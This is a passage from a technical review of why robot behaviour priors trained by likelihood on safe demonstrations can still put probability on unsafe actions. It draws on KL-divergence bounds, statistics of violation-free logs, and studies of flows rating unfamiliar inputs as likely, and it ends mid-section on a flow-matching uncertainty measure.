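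Some of these violations come from the task or the threshold more than from the policy. In one kitchen task that involved moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate, but in a small trial on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successful rollouts were unsafe.

Human judgement gives a much lower rate. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check videos of GR00T N1.5, a VLA, for drops and collisions as it did six pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa-365.

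| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 358 | 41 |
| Failure | 79 | 42 |

About 10% of the successes were unsafe. Fan and colleagues found that 56% of GR00T N1.5's successes were unsafe, but they tested a wider range of kitchen tasks and counted even a 5 mm nudge as unsafe. The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. Even by the more lenient standard, a success filter would keep about half of the unsafe rollouts and discard 79 safe ones.

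The filter can be stricter when a simulator reports contacts. For one of its datasets, *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) keeps only successes with no drops and minimal collisions, because its imitation learners were sensitive to the behaviour shown in the demonstrations. Fan and colleagues used the same kind of information to build 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout, and further trained the VLA π0.5 to prefer the safe one. Success labels could not have distinguished the two, because both rollouts in every pair succeeded. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

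### Labels, costs and the step at fault

Few datasets include violation labels despite their benefits, partly because success is much easier to define than a violation. In Slack and colleagues' example, an apple is either cut in half or it isn't, but a robot can misuse a knife in too many ways to list.

Judging recorded behaviour is also hard. Kim and colleagues started with 600 rollouts and dropped 80 that annotators had flagged for review, including some with very light contacts or objects that fell only a short way. Automatic labelling does not yet solve this problem. The best vision-language model they tested, after fine-tuning on their data, had an F1 score of 57 out of 100 on unsafe policy rollouts. F1 combines how many unsafe rollouts a model catches with how often its warnings are right. Even success labels can be wrong. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), 238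 of 500 simulated object transfers flagged as successful were failures, as were 159 of 500 insertions flagged as successful. The simulation varied friction widely, so ordinary datasets may have far fewer such errors.

Failures can also be expensive to record, since every hour on a real robot needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists failure and recovery data among six open challenges for the field. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) describes a collection of 4,545 failed and 657 successful trajectories. A trained policy, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned only on successes, produced just 207 of these trajectories, so people must have steered the robot through more than 4,300 failures by hand.

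Ordinary task failures are easier to collect, because every evaluation of an imperfect policy produces them. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released 3,118 real-robot rollouts from testing seven policies on twelve tasks, and 73% were failures. None of the eight other real-world benchmarks they compared had released its rollouts with labels. The difficulty of collecting failures therefore cannot fully explain why they are left out, at least for failures that break nothing. But the labels in *Rollout then Recycle* record only whether the robot achieved the goal and how well it finished, so they don't identify the unsafe rollouts.

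A label for a whole rollout also does not show where the mistake happened. A robot may reach, grasp and lift correctly before dropping the object near the end. Removing the rollout discards many good actions, but keeping it trains the policy on the bad one. *DexterityGen* (2025), a controller for robot hands, uses a rule of thumb that discards the last two seconds of any rollout ending in a dropped object and keeps the rest.

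That rule removes the mistake only if it comes shortly before the drop. In Kim and colleagues' policy rollouts, 34 of 39 drops came from an unstable grasp, with the object slipping while the robot carried it. The faulty action in these cases is the grasp, so a two-second cut could leave it in the training data if the carry is long.

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) ranks demonstrations from hospital and tutoring-software records by quality before learning from them. Adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them made the learned policies worse, but ranking made the mixed data useful. A later version of the method spreads each rollout's rank over its individual decisions, estimating how much each one contributed to the outcome, and performs better still.

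### Failed episodes in recent robot datasets

Developers now throw away fewer failures than they used to, but they often store them separately. *RoboMIND* (2024) removed about 5,000 failed trajectories during quality inspection and then released them as a collection of failure cases. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 trajectories covering diverse failures across 85 tasks. For 29,500 of them, annotations mark when each failure event happened, and the project uses these annotations mainly to train a reward model.

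"Quality" in a dataset's description may not refer to outcomes. Ye and colleagues merged more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings and marked 135 hours for exclusion. Their main checks are for sudden jumps in motion, extreme values and disagreements between recorded states and actions, so a smooth, accurately recorded collision would pass them.

π0.7 departs furthest from success-only training. Ai and colleagues include failures and low-quality attempts in the main training data, and attach a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mistake label to the model's prompt. Training still maximises an approximate log-likelihood, so a recorded mistake still gains probability, but mainly when the prompt describes a mistake. At run time the prompt asks for high quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues' examples of mistakes are failing to grasp an object and doing the wrong subtask. Whether a collision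 on the way to a success also counts may depend on the annotator.

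## What the likelihood objective constrains and what it leaves open

Suppose the filtering works perfectly and a log contains no unsafe steps. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, fit a behaviour prior to such a log by maximising the log-likelihood. They warn that the fitted policy "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts", because training may leave some probability outside the safe data. They therefore use the prior only as a constraint while training another policy offline. A short calculation gives the maximum probability that can remain on unsafe actions.

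### Two parts of the loss

The log loss of an action is its log-likelihood with the sign reversed. If $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\pi$ the model, the expected log loss in a state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{expert}}}\left[-\ln \pi(a \mid s)\right] = H\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

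$H$ is the demonstrator's *entropy*, the average of $-\ln \pi_{\text{expert}}$, which measures how much the demonstrator's choices vary. With discrete actions, it is 0 for someone who always lifts straight up and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for someone who tosses a coin to choose between two lifts. Training cannot change $H$, so all the improvement comes from reducing the KL divergence.

Undemonstrated actions appear in neither term and lose probability only because the total must be one. For a softmax policy, this loss of probability is easy to follow. Let $u_a$ be the score of action $a$. When the log contains the action $a^*$, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is

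$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a^*)}{\partial u_a} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] - \pi(a).$$

If the three lifts out of the box each start at probability 1/3 and the log contains only straight lifts, the first update raises the straight lift's score in proportion to 0.67 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.33 each. Once the slant and the press are down to probability 0.01 each, an update lowers their scores in proportion to only 0.01. With plain gradient ascent at a constant learning rate, their probability eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so each further halving takes about as long as all the training before it. The slant and the press receive identical updates throughout.

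A neural network shares weights across the actions it scores, so an update that raises the straight lift's score can also raise the score of any lift with similar features, safe or not.

### How much unsafe probability a given divergence allows

Assume the demonstrator never takes an unsafe action in state $s$, and let $q$ be the probability the model gives to unsafe actions there. Sort all actions into two groups, safe and unsafe. Merging outcomes like this never increases a KL divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove in a more general form. After merging, the demonstrator's probabilities are 1 and 0 and the model's are $1-q$ and $q$, so the divergence is just $\ln \frac{1}{1-q}$. The original divergence must be at least this large, which gives

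$$q \leq 1 - e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \| \pi)}.$$

The same calculation limits the total probability of everything the demonstrator never does, including the safe slant.

The bound cannot be improved without further information. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of conditioning a distribution on a set. Here, that means deleting a model's unsafe actions and rescaling the rest to get the demonstrator. The divergence then equals $\ln \frac{1}{1-q}$ exactly. A model can therefore match the relative frequencies of a demonstrator's safe actions perfectly, with its entire divergence coming from the probability it gives to unsafe actions.

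The total divergence over independent steps is the sum of the divergences at each step. The last column below shows the largest possible chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 such steps.

| KL divergence per step (nats) | Unsafe probability per step, at most | Over 100 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

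A divergence of 0.05 nats is compatible with a violation in nearly every rollout of 100 steps, even though it looks like a good fit and is well inside the 15% per-action limit that Slack and colleagues used in their main experiments. These figures are upper bounds, and an actual model could be much safer, either because most of its divergence comes from harmless differences between safe actions or because its violations cluster in a few rollouts.

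Training also controls only the average divergence over the states in the log. The bound still holds for averages, so an average divergence of 0.001 nats limits the average unsafe probability to 0.1%. But 999 states with a perfect fit and one with a divergence of 1 nat give the same average, and in that one state the model could choose an unsafe action up to 63% of the time. A small average divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a constraint that must hold in every state, like the one in SAFER.

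### Why the loss does not reveal the divergence

A developer needs the KL divergence to use the bound, but only the loss is measured during training. The two differ by the demonstrator's entropy, which is normally unknown. For example, a model might have a loss of 0.70 nats in a state where the demonstrator has two safe options, a slow lift and a fast one.

| Demonstrator's split between slow and fast | Entropy | KL divergence | Unsafe probability, at most |
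|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.375 | 31% |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 50% |

An almost perfect model of an erratic operator can have the same loss as a poor model of a consistent one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) similarly point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that, for image models, the entropy term is easy to ignore because it is constant during training, but it can vary widely between datasets. They also note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so a developer with camera images and seven-number motor commands can't simply compute it and subtract it from the loss.

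When actions are discrete, entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most the expected loss. The unsafe probability is therefore at most $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, even if the entropy is unknown. In the example, this bound is 50%, which is too loose to be much use.

Continuous actions lack even this ceiling, because the loss depends on the unit of measurement. A Gaussian demonstrator with a standard deviation of 1 cm has an entropy of 1.42 nats when distances are in centimetres, 3.72 nats when they are in millimetres, and a negative entropy when they are in metres. A perfect model's loss equals this entropy in each case, while its divergence from the demonstrator stays at zero.

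Differences in loss are easier to interpret. If two models have expected losses of 0.70 and 0.65 nats on the same data, the entropy cancels and the second model's divergence is exactly 0.05 nats lower. Because divergence cannot be negative, the first model's must be at least 0.05 nats. The second model's could still be large, so this comparison doesn't provide the upper bound that a safety argument requires.

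### What a log with no violations can prove

The bound assumes that the demonstrator's own unsafe probability is zero, and a finite log cannot establish that. If an action has probability $p$, it fails to appear in $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers use this formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial has had, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for that purpose. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) applies it to robots. The upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

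With 1,000 samples and no unsafe action, the limit is about 0.3%. A model that copied such a demonstrator perfectly could therefore have a 0.3% chance of a violation at each step, or about 26% over 100 independent steps. Reducing the 26% to 1% would take roughly 30,000 independent samples with no violation.

Independence is a strong assumption here. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and successive steps of one rollout are correlated even more strongly, so 1,000 steps from 20 rollouts may be closer to 20 independent samples than to 1,000.

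The formula is also weakest for individual states, which is where the safety constraint is strictest. A robot that works from camera images hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so most states in its log have one recorded action. With $n = 1$, the upper limit is 95%. Any tighter conclusion about a single state requires evidence from similar states, and the model's architecture largely determines which states count as similar.

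*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a related estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of samples whose type appears only once approximates the probability that the next sample will be of a new type. If 20 of 1,000 recorded lifts were of types that occurred only once, the operator's next lift would have about a 2% chance of being of a new type. The estimate does not show whether that lift would be safe.

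A careful learner should therefore leave some probability on actions it has not seen. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with no preference among the three lifts (formally, a uniform prior over their possible frequencies). After seeing 100 lifts, all of them straight, it gives the slant and the press a probability of 1/103 each, or just under 1%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this is a general feature of Bayesian imitation. In a novel setting, the imitator lacks the information to rule out many actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it has to treat them as plausible.

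### Exchanging the safe and unsafe lifts

More data on the straight lift would reduce the probability left for the other two, but it would never show which of them is dangerous. A second version of the box could have a wall of soft foam, so that pressing against it is harmless and does not count as a violation. A thin glass rod, invisible to the camera, could cross the path of the slanted lift and make that lift unsafe. The demonstrator lifts straight up in both versions, so the two logs are identical, and every model has the same likelihood in both. Any training method that receives only the log must therefore produce the same prior for both boxes.

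If that prior gives the slant probability $x$ and the press probability $y$, its unsafe probability is $y$ in the first box and $x$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $(x+y)/2$. A model that leaves 4.9% for the two undemonstrated lifts is unsafe at least 2.4% of the time in one of the boxes, however it splits that 4.9% between them. A prior is perfectly safe in both boxes only if it gives both lifts zero probability, which also excludes a safe lift in each box. To keep the slant and exclude the press, a method needs information beyond the demonstrations, and a single label marking the press as a violation would be enough.

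Real models do not give all undemonstrated actions the same probability, and this often helps. The Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 cm gives about 6% to drifts between 1.5 and 2.5 cm to the right and only 0.13% to pressing against the right-hand wall. The drifts are more probable because they are nearer to the demonstrations. With the glass rod in place, an action sampled from the same prior has about a 6% chance of breaking it. Smoothness therefore protects much less against hazards close to the demonstrated behaviour than against hazards far from it.

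A demonstrator's choices in other states may also contain clues about which actions are unsafe, such as a habit of avoiding visible walls. Turning those clues into a rule requires an assumption about why the demonstrator avoided something, and the likelihood of the recorded actions does not provide one.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a more abstract result of this kind. In their setting, an algorithm sees random examples from an unknown set of valid strings and knows only a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes the right one. It must learn to produce valid strings it has not seen. They show that for most collections of candidates, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot learn to cover all the valid strings while avoiding invalid ones. Part of the difficulty is that a guess that is too large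 is consistent with every valid example. If the algorithm also sees invalid examples, labelled as such, it can achieve both goals for any countable collection.

If strings stand for actions and validity for safety, this corresponds to learning from safe demonstrations with and without unsafe examples. The match is loose because the theorems concern infinite sets and unlimited data. The box is also harder in one respect, since Kalavasis and colleagues assume that every valid string eventually appears in the data, whereas the safe slant never appears in the box's data. They also cite a positive result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for any countable collection, an algorithm can learn from valid examples alone to produce only valid new strings if it may give up coverage. The counterpart for robots is a prior that stays safe by covering only some of the safe actions.

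### Policies with no hard edge

A prior could be narrow enough to exclude every unsafe action, but the usual model families do not allow this. A Gaussian, for example, gives every action a nonzero probability density. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, also point out that when training uses squared error instead of the full log-likelihood, the loss depends only on the centre of the Gaussian. The data then do not determine its width. In the box example, the press has a probability of 0.27% with a standard deviation of 1 cm and 4.6% with 1.5 cm. The squared-error loss is the same for both, so how often the robot hits the wall depends on the width the developer chooses.

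Developers often clip a Gaussian's samples to the range the motors can handle. Clipping moves any sample beyond the limit back to the limit, so a limit placed exactly at the wall, 3 cm out, would leave the chance of contact unchanged at 0.27%. A Beta distribution has a finite range, and using one need not reduce performance. With 20 demonstrations from a bounded expert in a simulated racing game, Petrazzini and Antonelo got their best results from plain cloning with a Beta policy. But the range is still set by what the motors can do, and their Beta policies give positive density to every action inside it, including any that would reach the wall.

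Flows like the one in PARROT start from a Gaussian and so inherit its unlimited support. Because they are continuous in both directions, they cannot split that support into separate regions. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a target distribution occupies two separate regions, a flow with a Gaussian base cannot match it exactly, and can approach it only by stretching or squeezing space without limit. In the paper's two-dimensional examples, a 10-layer flow visibly leaked probability into the gaps, and a 100-layer flow did better. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls this leakage "smearing".

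The gap between two demonstrated routes can be the most dangerous place, as it is for the racing driver who passes an obstacle on the left or on the right. Suppose the obstacle occupies everything within 1 metre of the centre line. A flow must map some codes into that space, because a continuous map cannot jump from one side to the other. If the map changes by 10 metres per unit of code around the centre, the codes between −0.1 and 0.1 hit the obstacle, and they make up 8% of random draws. At 100 metres per unit, the figure is 0.8%. It never reaches zero, but PARROT's type of flow has no fixed limit on its steepness, so in principle it can bring the figure as close to zero as the data warrant.

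Cornish and colleagues propose a modified flow that can learn a target's support exactly but no longer has an exact likelihood. That support would be the demonstrator's, so the flow would keep the driver out of the obstacle and also exclude the safe slant.

Hard limits also fit awkwardly with likelihood training, because the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one recorded action, including a mislabelled or unusual one. A model that gives every action a little probability avoids this penalty.

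### With unlimited safe data

The best reply to all of this is that the problem shrinks as the data grow. With enough safe demonstrations and a model able to represent the demonstrator, the KL divergence should approach zero, and the bound then forces the unsafe probability down with it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a precise version. They treat log-loss cloning as maximum likelihood estimation over whole rollouts. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$, then after $n$ independent rollouts, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

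$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \leq \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ is the distribution over rollouts that a policy produces. $D_{\mathrm{H}}^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over rollouts of the squared difference between the square roots of their two probabilities. A rollout with an unsafe action has probability zero under a safe demonstrator, so its term in the sum is the model's probability of that rollout. The model's total probability of producing an unsafe rollout is therefore no larger than the right-hand side.

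This strong guarantee does not require knowing the demonstrator's entropy. It covers the whole rollout, so for a fixed $|\Pi|$ it does not weaken as rollouts get longer. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates it with a different constant and the same dependence on $n$. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on the share of unsafe rollouts is 3.4% after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.034% after 100,000.

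A million policies is a tiny set, however. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and for a set that large the limit stays above 100% until the log holds more than 22 million rollouts. Counting settings is a crude measure of complexity, and networks commonly learn from far less data than it suggests. But without a better measure, the theorem gives no usable limit for a model of realistic size.

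Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. A model that only repeated its training text would also make no errors. Similarly, a robot that only replayed recorded lifts in the recorded states would be safe but nearly useless. Between these extremes, they prove a lower limit on the error rate of models whose probabilities are calibrated, which the standard likelihood objective encourages. If valid and invalid outputs are hard to distinguish using the data, such a model must make errors. The limit is meaningful only if invalid outputs greatly outnumber valid ones. That is plausible for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers and one right one, but not in the box, where two of the three lifts are safe.

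The probability that the model acts unsafely reaches zero only if several assumptions all hold. The demonstrator must never act unsafely, and the rollouts must be independent samples of the demonstrator acting in the environment where the model will act. The policy class must contain the demonstrator's policy but not be too large for the amount of data, and training must find the maximum of the likelihood.

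The assumption about the policy class fails whenever the demonstrator can see something the model cannot. Suppose an obstacle stands sometimes to the left of the box and sometimes to the right, outside the camera's view. The operator sees it and always moves the object to the other side. Every demonstration is safe, but the model sees identical images followed by left moves half the time and right moves the other half. Even with unlimited data, it learns to choose at random and hits the obstacle in half of its attempts. Its divergence from the operator's actual policy is ln 2, and at that divergence the bound allows a collision rate of exactly 50%.

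Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where the policy class does not contain the demonstrator, which they note can result from partial observability in robotics. Some error is then unavoidable, and log-loss training can add to it. They construct cases where the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, while the maximum-likelihood policy has one that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ times the length of the rollout. They also show that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step avoids this dependence on length, though other estimators can if given unlimited computation.

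Filtering undermines the assumption about sampling. Suppose an operator's hurried lifts make the gripper slip one time in ten, after which the arm swings into the wall. Removing every unsafe rollout leaves only the hurried lifts that went well. A model that copies them perfectly will still slip one time in ten, and will then be in a situation that the filtered log doesn't contain.

No amount of data constrains the policy in states the demonstrator never reaches. Two policies that agree in every state the demonstrator reaches assign the same likelihood to every possible log, even if one of them presses against the wall in every other state. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues holds for both, because it concerns a model that starts where the demonstrator started and acts on its own. But a downstream learner that chooses its own codes on a new task can take the prior into states where the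 two policies differ.

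## Why trained models can rate unfamiliar actions as likely

Any probability that a model does not give to recorded actions goes to other actions, and the model's structure, rather than the likelihood objective, largely determines which ones. There is evidence, mostly from models of images, that trained models can give high likelihood to inputs unlike their training data. Slack and colleagues use this evidence to support their stronger claim that priors trained on safe data can encourage unsafe behaviour.

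Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalising flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured scores in bits per dimension, the base-2 log loss divided by the 3,072 numbers in each image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

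| Images scored by the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images with every pixel the same | 0.589 |

The gap between house numbers and new photographs is about 1.08 bits per dimension, or 3,300 bits per image, so on a typical pair of images the model's density is roughly $2^{3300}$ times higher for the house number. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely than house numbers.

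### High density, low probability

A model can assign high density to a point and still rarely produce anything near it. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but when $d is large, there is so little volume near the centre that almost every draw lands at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. For 3,072 dimensions that distance is about 55, and the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical draw.

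The *typical set* is the region where the log-density is close to its average over the model's own samples. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that images of house numbers lie outside this set, in a region of high density that the model almost never samples from. This would explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like house numbers. They propose flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Their test caught several of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports success with a generalised version of the test and concludes that high likelihoods for outliers do not clearly prove that a model is badly calibrated.

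A downstream learner chooses its codes instead of sampling them, so it could still directly reach a high-density region that the prior almost never samples.

### Simple images and local detail

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a different explanation, based on entropy. A model's expected log loss on images from outside the training data is also the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence. House numbers vary less than photographs, so their entropy is probably lower, and this can outweigh a larger divergence. Even a perfect model of the photographs could then give house numbers a higher average log-likelihood. But if the two kinds of image did not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models do not give this result, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that imperfect fit may be part of the explanation.

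The 2018 experiments also support this. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs in CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10. Reducing the contrast of images from either dataset raised their likelihood.

The structure of flows also contributes to high likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) studied affine coupling layers, the building blocks of both Glow and PARROT. On images, a coupling layer predicts some pixels from the others, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict well on almost any smooth image without representing what the image shows.

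Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested this idea with a model that uses only nearby pixels. On CIFAR-10 images, it scored 3.25 bits per dimension, compared with 3.12 for a full model. On house numbers, both scored 2.13, so using the wider image made no difference there. The full model scored 3.33 on photographs of celebrities, worse than on CIFAR-10, so unfamiliar images do not always get the higher likelihood.

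Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training score cannot rule out much worse behaviour. For any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite list of other points, there is another density that is identical to the first at the training points and arbitrarily high at the other points. They construct it by keeping the original density in tiny balls around the training points and moving the rest of the probability, at least half the total, to small regions around the other points.

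Applied to the box, this gives a model that presses against the wall at least half the time but has the same log-likelihood on the training log as the original. This is consistent with the KL bound on unsafe probability, because that bound concerns expected loss over everything the demonstrator might do. Testing the model on new safe lifts would reveal the problem, since it gives almost all of them zero density. Less extreme alternatives would be harder to detect. Which model training finds depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

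### From pixels to motor commands

Some of these mechanisms in image models do not apply to action priors. PARROT's density covers only seven numbers. A seven-dimensional Gaussian's density is about 33 times higher at the centre than at a typical draw, compared with $e^{1536}$ times for the image model. High density still doesn't imply high probability, since only about 0.5% of draws land within one standard deviation of the centre, but the gap is far smaller.

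The prior is also conditional on the camera image, so it does not have to model the image's pixels. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite arrangement, models that score an image given a label such as "dog". Swapping the right label for a wrong one hardly changed the likelihood. A difference of around ten in the log-likelihood is enough to make the model nearly certain of the right label, but the log-likelihood of the whole image runs into the thousands. An action prior has no pixel term to outweigh the action in this way.

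Fetaya and colleagues' argument does suggest a different weakness in maximum likelihood, which rewards a model for using information only as far as it helps to predict the output. If the position of a wall rarely changes what the demonstrator does, representing the wall in the prior does little to raise the likelihood, however important the wall is for safety.

Flows are also better at telling familiar data from unfamiliar data when the inputs are not raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features that an image classifier had extracted, and the flows gave familiar data the higher average likelihood. For flows trained on celebrity photographs or house numbers, the likelihood separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher likelihood than a random house-number image 73% of the time. Flows also gave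 familiar data higher likelihood in ordinary tables of measurements, which arguably resemble motor commands more than pixels do.

Even in low dimensions, a model with the wrong shape can rate unfamiliar actions as likely. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the fitted density peaks at a point that is highly unusual in the data. The same can happen with the racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side. If half the recorded positions are 2 metres to the left and half are 2 metres to the right, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on the obstacle and has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Its density is about 0.20 per metre at the obstacle and 0.12 at the recorded positions, so the model rates the crash as more likely than anything the driver did. PARROT's flow is more flexible than a single Gaussian, which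 makes an error this large less likely.

### Unsafe actions under PARROT

Slack and colleagues scored held-out state–action pairs from their grasping tasks and examined how many unsafe pairs fell in the high-likelihood region. PARROT gave unsafe pairs high likelihoods, even though its training data contained only safe steps from successful rollouts. The likelihoods were much lower under SAFER, which also trains against unsafe actions. The paper shows this comparison in a chart but does not state the percentages in the text.

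This supports the claim that a model trained only on safe data can still assign high density to unsafe actions. It is weaker evidence that the cause is the same as in image models, because the unsafe pairs were not very unfamiliar. The same scripted policy, with random noise added to its movements, produced both the safe and the unsafe data, whereas house numbers and photographs of horses have no common origin.

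An ordinary smooth fit could partly explain why trained models rate unfamiliar actions as likely. Suppose a script lifts straight up with random sideways drift that has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and there is a wall 1 cm away on either side. About 32% of lifts touch a wall. Deleting those lifts leaves drifts with a standard deviation of 0.54 cm, and a Gaussian fitted to them assigns a 6.4% probability to touching a wall. The fitted density is almost the same for a lift that just touches a wall as for one that just misses it.

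In this example, every unsafe drift still has a lower density than every safe one. That ordering can fail when a comparison combines different states, as the comparison by Slack and colleagues appears to do. In a state where demonstrated drifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, a drift of 0.2 cm has a density of 0.54 per centimetre. In a state where the standard deviation is 1 cm, even the most likely drift has a density of only 0.40. An unsafe pair can therefore rank high because it comes from a state that requires precision. Ranking actions separately within each state would remove this problem.

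Slack and colleagues also report that PARROT's violations spiked early in reinforcement learning, when the learner was still relying most on actions the prior rated as more likely. The violation count measures safety more directly than a density does, because each violation is an actual contact with the box.

The evidence that the prior encouraged those contacts is mixed. PARROT had more violations than SAC learning from scratch on three of the six test tasks and fewer on the other three. PARROT's totals ranged from 13, on a task where SAC had 1,055, to 6,332, on a task where SAC had 2,045. SAC almost never completed a task, so its arm may have spent its time in different places from PARROT's. All six tasks use the same simulated arm and the same kind of hazard, so they are weak evidence for a general claim about behaviour priors.

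### Scores for failing robot policies

Recent work on robot failures rarely measures action likelihood, partly because many current policies do not provide it directly. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) explains that a flow-matching policy defines its density only implicitly, through the process that turns noise into an action. It also warns that a policy can assign high likelihood to plausible actions and still fail once its own actions lead it away from the demonstrated states.

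In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successes and used them to look for failures in diffusion and flow-matching policies. Their density-based scores apply to the robot's observations (features of the camera images and the robot's own position), not to its actions. Picking the best of several scores in each setting gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, so guessing gives 50%. Density models can therefore help to identify unfamiliar observations, which a simple reading of the image results would not suggest, but the detectors still make many mistakes.

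Their most consistent score, logpZO, maps an observation back to noise and measures how far that noise lies from the centre. It leaves out the factor in a flow's density that accounts for stretching and squeezing. In the Glow experiments, that factor raised the likelihood of house numbers above that of photographs, while the noise part ranked house numbers slightly lower, as it should. Dropping the factor does not fully solve the problem, because house numbers still scored higher when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow in which the factor was constant.

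Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, examine the actions themselves. A flow-matching policy moves from noise to an action in $T$ steps, and at each step its velocity $v_t$ points towards its current estimate of the final action. If only one action fits the situation, that estimate stays put and the path is straight. They measure how much the path bends:

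$$\text{accel} = \frac{T \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert v_t \rVert}.$$

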